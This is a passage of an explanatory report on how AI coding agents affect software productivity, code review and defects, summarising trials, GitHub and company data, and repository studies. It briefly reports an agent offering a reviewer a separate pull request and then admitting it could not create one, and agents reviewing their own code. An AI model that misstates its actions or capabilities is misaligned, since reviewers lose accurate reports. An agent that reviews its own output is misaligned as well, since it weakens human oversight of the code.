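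Agents also change which tasks people attempt. METR distinguishes the gain on tasks people would have done anyway, the gain on new tasks they take up because of AI, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose an agent takes one hour to build a chart that would have taken twenty hours by hand, but the team considers the chart worth at most two hours of work. The agent is 20 times as fast on that task, but it at most doubles the value of the hour spent.

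Future trials could also overstate the benefit of AI tools. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, which would make the tools seem more helpful.

### Newer designs for trials of agents

Few trials have tested agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all the productivity studies it reviews as tests of completion or chat tools. That is slightly too strong, since developers in METR's first trial used Cursor's agent on 55% of the issues where AI was allowed. However, that agent could do far less than current ones.

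One way to stop people from holding back tasks is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. The pilot randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

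Everyone in the pilot could use AI, which should make it easier to recruit keen users. But without a no-AI group, the pilot could only measure how much more one model helps than another. It could not show whether Opus 4.6 had doubled people's speed or added nothing. The running time of a script is also unusually easy to score. In most software work, someone has to judge whether the change does the right thing, and that may take as long as before.

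Trials can also randomise people instead of tasks. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, did this with social scientists, who also write code to analyse data. Its paper *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave 400 researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents free access to Claude Code for two months. At a six-month follow-up, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

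Six months is a short time to produce academic papers, and the control group could still use AI. Free access raised the share of researchers who used AI for analysis by only seven percentage points, from 35% to 42%, so the trial compared two groups with fairly similar habits. Even so, its result differs from that of a simple comparison, in which researchers who had chosen to adopt agents produced more research than those who had not. Part of that extra output may be due to the kind of person who adopts a new tool early.

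### Whether other developers can build on the code

Code quality was a secondary concern in most trials. In METR's first trial, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on each issue after review when they could use AI, and 9 minutes when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and Becker and colleagues saw no sign of worse pull requests. All the code had to satisfy the same strict reviewers, so developers would have spent time fixing most flaws in AI-written code instead of leaving them in the project. The developers also wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour of forecast work. This increase would give reviewers more to read, but it could be due to chance.

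Borg and colleagues describe a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank by Chatterjee and colleagues, in which about 100 participants solved programming exercises in Python. Those with Copilot finished 42.3% faster and produced fewer bugs. Short exercises are a weak test of code quality, though, because nobody has to change the code later.

Borg and colleagues ran a trial from late 2024 to January 2025, mainly to study how using AI to write code affects how easily other developers can change it later. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a recipe-search application written in Java, submitting 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second stage, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Nearly all the participants in both stages were professionals. If AI had led people to write code that worked but was hard to follow,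 developers in the second stage should have struggled more with the AI-assisted solutions.

| Result of the second stage | Starting from code written with AI | Starting from code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend the code | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth, a maintainability score out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that the tests ran | 70% | 70% |
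| Average self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial can't rule out harm. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second stage to detect a medium-sized effect, but they got 75. The confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more, and an extra 38 minutes would be a substantial delay on a job that takes under three hours. Many of the times are also participants' own estimates, because about half of all participants did not finish in one sitting.

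Borg and colleagues randomised who received which code, but not who wrote the code with AI. They drew the AI group from people who preferred to work that way, partly to stop participants from breaking the rules, and it contained more Java beginners. That group's median time was 30.7% shorter in the first stage, but this compares different kinds of people rather than randomly assigned groups. Differences between the people who wrote the code could also have hidden an effect of AI on the code. The researchers adjusted for Java skill in part of their analysis, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

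The developers in the second stage tended to follow the structure of the code they inherited. Of those who started from AI-assisted code, 18% introduced an overcomplicated condition, compared with 3% of the others. Typically, the code already checked two search terms in one condition, and the new developer added a third. Those who started from code written without AI more often introduced a different fault, passing too many simple values between functions (26% compared with 8%). With so many types of fault to compare, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

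Volume may be a bigger problem for reviewers. Four of the solutions written with AI added more than 2,000 lines, while none of the others added more than 660. One participant who relied on AI as much as possible added 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500. Most of those lines were comments, tests and a styling library, and the result had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first stage. CodeHealth is an average over the files, so it doesn't fall simply because there is more code to review.

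The trial excluded any solution that failed the acceptance tests, so it measured the maintainability of working code, not how often AI leads to faulty code. It also took place before most developers used agents. Many developers in METR's follow-up did use them, and some participants said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. METR gives no measurements of these differences, but they mean that its time estimates may compare finished work of unequal quality. None of the results above concerns security.

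### Costs to reviewers and errors that appear later

METR's first trial counted the time authors spent before and after review, but not the time reviewers spent. If AI saves an author an hour but adds an hour to a reviewer's work, such a trial records a gain.

Trials that randomise people within a team have a further problem, because the two groups review each other's work. Suppose ten developers each complete ten changes a month. Five of them receive an AI tool and now complete twelve each. The other five spend more time reviewing, so they complete only nine each. Comparing the two groups suggests that the tool raised output by a third, but the team's total has risen by only 5%, from 100 changes to 105, with half the team using the tool. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by randomising whole teams that do not review one another's code, but they would need many teams.

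Errors that surface late are harder to study. Any of these trials would have counted the late-fee change in the invented billing example as a quickly completed task. The second stage of Borg and colleagues' trial would have exposed such an error only if the next developer's work happened to depend on the faulty code.

A longer trial could follow the code for a year, but by then the team would probably have replaced the tools under test. Company records cover longer periods, but companies usually don't assign the tools at random. Code from the two groups also mixes. A billing error, for example, may come from a line that one developer wrote with AI, a second edited by hand and a third copied, so researchers could not clearly attribute it to either group.

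## Company and platform data on output, review time and finished software

Records from code platforms and company systems can show pass-through, the share of a gain in coding that reaches the finished product. But the developers and firms in these records chose when to adopt AI, so researchers have to find a fair comparison.

### GitHub developers before and after they adopt AI

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal usage data to study more than 100,000 developers. The autocomplete users adopted it in 2022, and the agent users adopted them in 2025.

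This matched event study pairs each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had a similar record of commits over the previous 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. It tracks the matched developer's work in that earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. It then compares how each person's output changed, mainly between the 11 weeks before adoption and weeks 21 to 30 after it, to leave out the burst of experimentation that follows a new tool.

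People often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could make the tool look more useful than it is. To gauge this error, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines, made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker may itself raise output, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the error, compared with an estimate of 109% for sync agents.

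| Change in weekly activity | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not reported | 30% |

The study's main results, rounded from these totals, are 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The totals slightly exaggerate the gap between commits and releases, because async agents cannot publish releases themselves and so add only to the commits. Without async agents, commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, so the gap is still large.

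The percentages are also averages of each developer's own change, so they can be much larger than the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Sync agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A company with full-time developers should probably expect a gain closer to 62%.

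The release results come from a smaller group, because the method requires developers to have published something in the 11 weeks before adoption. Only 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the commit analysis met that condition. Demirer and colleagues also analysed developers with different levels of past activity separately, and the gains were still smaller for releases than for lines of code, so the change of sample probably does not explain the whole pattern. The release gain was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's sync agent and for Codex.

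Counting releases can also understate progress. A team that publishes on the first of every month will have twelve releases a year whether each contains five new features or ten.

As a further check, the researchers compared their autocomplete result with the workplace experiments by Cui and colleagues, which found a 26% gain, and judged the two consistent. The results agree less closely than that suggests, because the experiments counted pull requests, for which the event study's estimate is 11%. Its 36% estimate is for commits.

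### Why more code yields little more output

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review or coordination. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When the elasticity is high, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce reviewing time, but at zero the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the scarcer one limits output. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions, so extra code adds little unless people also have more time to check and integrate it.

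The formula for one stage, with equal weights on both inputs, is

output = (½*x*ʳ + ½*h*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where r = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *x* is the work arriving from earlier stages, *h* is human effort at this stage, and *σ* is the elasticity. Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. An elasticity of 0.25 makes *r* equal to −3.

If AI raises the arriving work to 2.8 times its old level, matching the 180% gain in commits, and human effort stays the same, *x*⁻³ is about 0.046, the sum in brackets is 0.523, and output is about 1.24 times its old level. Unlimited arriving work would raise output to only 1.26 times its old level. With 2.8 times the arriving work and 50% more human effort, output would reach 1.80 times its old level.

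The equal weights are illustrative. The researchers estimate weights of 0.75 for arriving work and 0.25 for human effort. With those weights, 2.8 times the arriving work yields 1.52 times the output from one stage, and more arriving work alone can't raise that output above 1.59 times. The gain shrinks further at each later stage.

The researchers chose the weight and the elasticity to fit the autocomplete results, since autocomplete helps directly only with writing lines of code. Starting from the observed 228% gain in lines, their formula gives these predictions:

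| Measure | Observed gain from autocomplete | Gain the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The model fits well, but it has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. The estimate of 0.25 also depends heavily on the steep fall from lines to files. If autocomplete makes code longer without making it do more, part of that fall is unrelated to human effort. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers accept or reject each suggestion, but a developer may well accept one longer than what they would have typed.

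How much AI could eventually raise output depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited arriving work would double output if the elasticity were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if it were 0.75. At 1 or above, output could grow without limit. The researchers call the model highly stylised and their estimate suggestive.

The autocomplete results are also poor evidence that review is the bottleneck. Most of the gain disappears before a colleague sees the work. It is down to 11% when developers open their pull requests, and 10% for releases. For sync agents, more of the fall comes later, from 65% for pull requests to 20% for releases, but that period includes final testing and decisions about when to publish as well as review.

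In a June 2026 post about the paper by Demirer and colleagues, the blogger at Muratbuffalo considers the production-line picture superficial because coding is not linear and one commit routinely changes fifty files. The blogger still finds the picture useful for seeing how human gatekeeping and coordination limit output at the later stages.

These limits may ease as tools improve. The fitted model predicts only about a third of the gains in files, commits and pull requests from sync agents. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents help with those later stages directly. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The study's activity data end in March 2026 and so exclude the stronger models released since.

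### More apps but no more use of them

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces to find out whether the extra software reaches users. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps in Google's Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

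For every marketplace except SourceForge, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The finding that total usage did not rise therefore applies only to new apps.

A larger share of new apps and extensions also did not draw even a small audience. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

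The researchers conclude that the additional apps brought consumers little benefit, but ratings and downloads are weak evidence for this. A booking app that a small clinic commissions for its patients could be valuable and never receive ten ratings. The figures also leave out software that companies build for themselves and improvements to existing apps. Low usage does not imply that the new apps work badly, either. As Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, people have limited time to discover apps, so average use could fall even if quality stayed the same.

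### Records from inside companies

The GitHub data cover only public repositories. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies companies, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. These records combine code activity, calendars and AI usage with data from Jira, where teams track their tasks. A resolved Jira issue is closer to finished work than a pull request is, because a team resolves an issue only once it has put the work into use.

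Their method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, compares firms that adopted AI at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January and another in September. Between January and August, pull requests per developer rise from 10 to 14 a month at the first firm and from 10 to 11 at the second. The second firm's increase of one is an estimate of how much the first firm's would have risen without agents, so the estimated effect is three extra pull requests a month, or 30%, instead of four. The researchers combine many such comparisons.

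The method assumes that without AI, early and late adopters would have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth. The assumption would fail if, for example, firms tended to buy agents while reorganising their teams.

The paper has changed as data have come in. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The November version covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream. The November data run to August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The November figures below come from Woodruff's summary of the results.

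| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant rise; a gain above 12% ruled out | 13.7% more, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | 56.1% longer |
| Comments in review | More | 38.6% more per change |

In the August version, firms wrote clearly more code with agents but did not resolve significantly more issues. The November version suggests that some of the gain reaches finished work. Its estimated gain of 13.7% is slightly above the highest gain compatible with the August version's data. Agents may have improved during the five extra months, and firms may have learned to use them better, but the sample of firms also changed. Woodruff does not report which of these mattered.

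In the November figures, the gain in resolved issues was about 38% as large as the gain in pull requests. For sync agents on GitHub, the gain in releases was about 31% as large as the gain in pull requests. The similarity may be a coincidence, since issues and releases are very different units, but in both studies finished work grew much less than proposed work.

Earlier AI assistants, such as autocomplete and chat, had much smaller effects in companies. In the August version, they raised commits by 9%, but the estimated gains of 12% in lines of code and 5% in pull requests could have been due to chance. Assistants did not significantly increase the number of resolved issues in either version.

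The company estimates are far below those from GitHub. Chen and Stratton suggest that this is because the company estimates measure the effect of adoption across a whole firm, including developers who rarely or never use the tool. If only half the developers use an agent and each of them writes 60% more code, the firm's total rises by about 30%.

Agents might also lead teams to take on larger tasks, and a count of issues would miss that part of the gain. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change after adoption. They also counted completed epics, Jira's term for whole projects or features, and found no significant increase in the August version.

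### Whether review accounts for the missing output

In the August version, Chen and Stratton attribute the incomplete pass-through from agents to a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. According to Woodruff, the November version adds that changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and active review then took 58.5% longer.

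Longer waits for review do not necessarily reduce output. If every change took two days longer to approve but teams eventually merged them all, a firm would still finish as much work each month, just two days later. Review reduces output only if unmerged changes pile up, teams drop changes, or developers spend time on reviewing and revising that they would otherwise have spent on new work.

Some evidence suggests that developers' time shifted in this way. Woodruff reports estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The rise in review labour is only slightly larger than the rise in pull requests and almost the same as the 44% rise in lines of code. If these figures are comparable, reviewers spent about as much effort per line as before. The 58.5% increase in active review time would then mostly be time that passed while a review was open, including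 waiting for the author to respond, rather than extra hours of reading.

Woodruff attributes the gap between extra pull requests and extra finished work to errors that reviewers caught and sent back. Those errors probably explain some of the gap, since more changes needed revision. But developers may also be splitting the same task into more pull requests, or making changes that nobody records in Jira. Product managers may not be deciding what to build any faster. The data fit a review bottleneck well, but they don't show that review accounts for the whole gap.

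### Review that is failing, or working under load

Slower approval could mean that overloaded reviewers are letting errors through, or that review still works but takes longer because there is more to read and correct. A team that looks only at the delay might remove checks that are still catching errors.

Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in AI-written code by approving it without proper checks, and that their software breaks more often as a result. The November version changed Woodruff's mind. Reviewers commented more on each change, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. If reviewers had stopped checking code properly while developers submitted over a third more pull requests, bug reports should have increased.

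This is the better reading for the average firm in the sample, though the evidence has gaps. Comments may have increased because the submitted code was worse, not because reviewers were stricter. Bug reports are a limited measure of quality, and the paper has no data on outages, as Woodruff points out. One of the study's 21 interviews concerned a company where AI-written changes had caused outages and a senior engineer must now approve such code. Companies that pay to analyse their engineering work may also be more disciplined than others.

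Some errors also go unreported for a long time, as the late-fee mistake in the invented billing example did. A firm that adopted agents in early 2026 might have accumulated many such errors by August without a rise in bug reports. Review could also have failed at some firms without worsening the average, if other firms improved.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders. Of those surveyed, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. About 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

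CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and would benefit from results that make review look like the main problem. The answers are also opinions, not measurements, and an organisation that relies on agents for review may still have people read the code afterwards. In the November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments, according to Woodruff.

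Jellyfish has an interest too, since it sells the analytics that produced the company data. When it announced a preliminary version of the Harvard study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. The later versions only partly support this. More of the submitted code needed revision, so the quality of what developers send to review seems to have fallen, but the number of bugs reported afterwards stayed about the same. The researchers state that Jellyfish checked their manuscript only for proprietary information.

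Around 40% of teams achieve both high throughput and high stability, according to *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed*, a commentary on findings from DORA, the research programme on software delivery. The commentary attributes this to the teams having built up their capacity to verify work before AI increased the volume. That is plausible, but the 40% figure alone cannot confirm it, because the same teams might also have simpler products or more experienced staff.

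### Reviewers who already know the code

According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews in the November data. The commentary also gives a figure of 17.2% for reviewers chosen at random. The two numbers add up to 100%, so the second may be the share of reviews by people who did not know the code. It is therefore safer not to treat it as a comparison.

If familiarity is necessary for good review, a company's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its software. Suppose a company has 40 developers, but only three know its billing system. Together they review 30 billing changes a month, or ten each. If agents raise the monthly total to 41, each of the three has to review almost 14, and if one of them leaves, the other two have to review more than 20 each. Hiring five more developers would not help until some of them had learned how billing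 works.

However, the finding does not show that reviewers need to be familiar with the code. Many teams routinely send changes to the people who maintain the affected code, so the figure could be the same even if outsiders reviewed just as well. To find out, researchers would have to compare the errors that familiar and unfamiliar reviewers miss in similar changes.

Reviewers who know the system will probably do better on some errors, such as the wrong unit in the billing example. But people who built the same system may share a mistaken belief about it. In that case, a second reviewer from a team that uses the system's output could catch more than another maintainer would.

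Pressure to speed up review is likely to grow. Woodruff describes a simulation in the November paper. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Nobody has been able to test these model results, and they vary with how strongly the model assumes that coding and review depend on each other. Woodruff is concerned that managers will see the larger number and loosen approval rules, which would shorten approval times as effectively as better tools or smaller changes would.

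AI may also reduce the number of people who know the code well enough to review it. Developers have learned systems partly by writing them, and they may learn less when an agent writes the code. Kerner reports that only 26% of respondents to the LeadDev survey were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. These studies did not measure whether the number of familiar reviewers is falling. If it is, review could slow further even at firms where the amount of new code has stopped growing.

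## Repository records of review and of the defects that remain

Public repositories keep the comments on each change and every later edit, so researchers can study what reviewers write and what happens to the code they approve. Company totals can show that review takes longer, but they lack this detail. Several of the studies below draw on AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. These studies therefore describe agents well behind current ones and share any errors in the dataset's labels. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) audited 325 merged pull requests from AIDev by hand. An agent alone made the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person both made some in 22%, and a person made them all in 6%.

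### Agent pull requests with no recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular AIDev projects. About 61% had no recorded review. The other 12,975 divide as follows:

| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI agents | 7,625 | 59% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 31% |
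| Only people | 1,316 | 10% |

Human activity was visible on 5,350 pull requests, or 16% of the total. Of people's comments, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting failure, and 7% were commands to other automated systems. Duma and colleagues count the remaining 65% as human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism.

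Someone may have read a pull request carefully even if it has no recorded review. Maintainers can read a diff and merge it without writing anything, and the study counts even an approval without comments as no review. Some developers also review the code before opening a pull request, which, according to Rahman and colleagues, was the usual way to work with OpenAI's Codex in 2025. In that case, the person who asked for the work may have read it closely, but nobody else did.

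The 61% figure also depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the agent-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. People took a visible part in almost the same share of each, 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. In the remaining repositories, about 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review.

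In the shared repositories, people were the only reviewers for 25% of reviewed human-written pull requests and 8% of reviewed agent-written ones. About 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A person may write an instruction such as "fix the failing test" after reading the code closely or instead of doing so, so the number of comments is a poor measure of human oversight.

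### Instant merges and changes that stall

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 agent pull requests from the same dataset and found that 28.3% merged within a minute. These were smaller than the others (a median of 68 changed lines compared with 104) and touched critical configuration files less often (7.1% compared with 18.4%).

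The way people used Codex probably explains the instant merges better than Dao and colleagues' interpretation, which is that agents do very well on narrow tasks. By the paper's figures for each agent, Codex accounts for about 98% of the instant merges. About 43% of its pull requests merged that fast, compared with 3% or less for Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot. If developers had looked at Codex's work before opening the pull request, they could merge it immediately. The records don't show whether a developer had studied the code or only glanced at it.

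Projects accepted 69% of the pull requests that took longer than a minute. Only 3.8% of the 2,364 pull requests the paper examined were abandoned, although it describes agents as frequently giving up once a person asks for changes. It counts a pull request as abandoned if the project rejected it after human feedback and no new commit followed for more than 14 days. The abandonment rate was 10% for Codex and under 1% for Devin.

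The definition leaves out open pull requests that nobody is working on, so the true rate of stalled work is probably higher. There is also no comparison with human authors, who abandon changes too. An agent may stop responding because the person who gave it the task lost interest or decided that the reviewer was right to reject the change.

Dao and colleagues also trained a model to predict, at submission, which 20% of pull requests would attract the most comments and reviews. The 20% it ranked highest included 69% of those that did. Much of the model's predictive power came from the size of the change, although size alone worked much less well in repositories the model had not seen. A team could use such predictions to plan reviewers' time, but not to tell whether a change is wrong. The invented late-fee change was tiny and would probably rank near the bottom.

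### What people and AI reviewers comment on

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. AI agents started 56% of them. Agents almost always reviewed code people had submitted under their own names. People reviewed agent-written code in 6,519 conversations, while agents did so in only 928, and in 94% of those 928 the agent was reviewing its own work.

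More than 95% of the agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. About half of people's comments also suggested improvements, but people asked far more questions. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments tried to understand the change or the reason for it. That share fell to 17% for agent-written code, while the share of comments that only told the author what to change rose from 12% to 33%. Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent why it did something. If so, they learn less about the change than they would from talking with a colleague.

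Conversations between people and agents about agent-written code were 11.8% longer on average than reviews of human-written code. Extra comments don't always mean closer scrutiny. In one exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create one.

The study also traced explicit suggestions, in which a reviewer proposes replacement code. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people. Because the agents made more suggestions, each group contributed about 14,500 adopted ones. But developers had to sort through about six AI suggestions for each one they adopted, compared with fewer than two suggestions from people.

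Zhong and colleagues studied why developers rejected AI suggestions by reading 383 unadopted ones that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 29% of cases. In 24%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the comment was probably useful even though the suggestion counts as rejected. In another 16%, the change was unnecessary or someone had already made it. These proportions may not apply to suggestions that nobody answered, and at least 85% of the conversations that an agent started ended with its first comment.

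Adoption rates may also overstate the quality of human suggestions. A human reviewer can often refuse to approve a change until the author complies, so developers may accept some suggestions to get their work merged. But part of the gap between human and AI adoption rates seems to come from human reviewers' knowledge of the project. Developers adopted 76% of the human suggestions that passed on such knowledge, for instance that the team had renamed a class, and AI agents rarely made such suggestions.

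The adopted AI suggestions also added slightly more code than the human ones, an average of 0.24 lines compared with 0.09, and slightly raised complexity, whereas human suggestions lowered it. These differences are too small to matter in any one review but could add up in a project that accepts thousands of suggestions.

### Flaws that enter the code and stay

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 320 pull requests labelled as AI co-authored with 150 that it treated as human-written. Its automated review reported an average of 10.83 issues per AI pull request, about 1.7 times the 6.45 per human one, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*.

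This is a vendor's count of review findings, many of which may not be real defects. The count is per pull request, so AI changes would score worse if they were merely longer. The tool's standard for severity also seems low, since it reported 240 critical issues per 100 human-written pull requests, an average of more than two each.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects. To find new issues, they ran static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without executing it, on the files before and after each commit. They then looked for each new issue in the latest version of the project.

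The researchers counted 484,366 new issues. About 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables or error handlers that hide every failure. 6% were errors that could make the program fail, and 5% were security weaknesses. The issues were concentrated in 9% of the commits, and all the errors that could make the program fail came from about 0.5% of the commits. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues and found that about 86% were real.

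Of the issues that could be traced, 22.7% were still present. In a script for Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and the error remained for more than three weeks. Devin committed code in December 2024 that sent requests to a web service without a time limit, so the program could wait forever for a reply, and that code has not changed since.

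The age of the issues made little difference to whether they remained. About 21% of those introduced in the last three months were still there, compared with 23% of those more than nine months old. If developers removed flaws at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would be left. This could be because developers fix or overwrite most flaws soon after they appear and seldom return to the rest, although the older commits also came from earlier tools and a different mix of projects.

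The study does not compare AI commits with human ones, because the researchers could not find commits that they could safely assume were free of AI. It therefore can't show that AI code leaves more flaws behind than human code does. The AI commits removed about 7,000 more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security weaknesses as they fixed.

Liu and colleagues count an issue as gone if someone deletes or rewrites the file containing it, even if that person never noticed the issue. Static analysis also misses mistakes that look like normal code, such as a line that wrongly adds 15 to a balance.

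### Projects that adopted Cursor

A count of individual flaws is a poor measure of a whole project's condition. He, Miller and colleagues (*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the editor with a built-in agent, by March 2025. They dated adoption from the first Cursor configuration file in the repository and compared each project with similar ones that had no such file, using a staggered difference-in-differences design like the one in the company study.

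| Outcome after adoption | Average change | How it developed |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 29% more | Large rise at first, gone after two months |
| Commits | No significant change | 55% more in the first month, 15% more in the second |
| Static-analysis warnings | 30% more | Lasting |
| Code complexity | 42% more | Lasting |
| Share of duplicated lines | No significant change | |

The projects produced code faster for about two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained afterward. Much of the rise in warnings seems to come from the amount of code. In a second analysis that adjusted for changes in each project's size, Cursor had no significant separate effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. A project that had grown as fast with hand-written code might have collected nearly as many warnings.

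He and colleagues also estimate that warnings and complexity slow later work, which would create a cycle in which early speed leads to delay. But they calculate that complexity would have had to more than triple to cancel the boost from Cursor, and it rose by 42%. They consider it highly plausible that many developers also became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. The configuration file shows only that someone set Cursor up. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing that file, although they may edit it more in busy months.

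The gains lasted longer in the study by Demirer and colleagues, which followed people instead of projects and mostly covered later tools. The brief gain that He and colleagues measured is therefore a poor guide to current agents. Agents have become much more productive, so the growth in code that somebody must maintain is likely to be more relevant now.

### Long-lived code may be sound or untouched

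Rahman and colleagues tested whether developers replace agents' code sooner than people's, as they might if it were poor, and found that agents' code tended to last longer. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests, written by agents or people in the same 215 repositories, until someone changed or deleted each line or 2025 ended. By the end of the year, developers had modified 28% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's. At any given time, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be modified than a human line in the same repository.

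These figures give every pull request equal weight. When every line counts equally instead, the difference is no longer statistically significant, because a few huge pull requests dominate. The researchers give an example of 100 pull requests, in which one adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody changes. Developers have then modified 91% of the lines, but all of those lines came from one pull request.

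Code can last because it works, because nobody has found its defects, or because nobody has had a reason to open the file. Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether anyone would modify it than the words in its code. Some of the difference between agents and people was also related to where their code was. About 36% of the lines from the agents that developers supervise most closely were in test files, compared with 24% of human lines, and developers change test files less often.

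In the billing example, the late-fee line would have survived as long as nobody noticed the mistake. A study of code lifetime would have counted it as a success, even after the instalment module had copied the wrong unit. Such a study can also count good code as a failure, because developers often replace it when they add a feature.

The reasons people change code can help separate these cases. In the Concordia data, 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code, a difference too small to be statistically clear. But the researchers classified commits by keywords in their messages. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), found that keyword rules agreed with human judgement much less closely than language models did.

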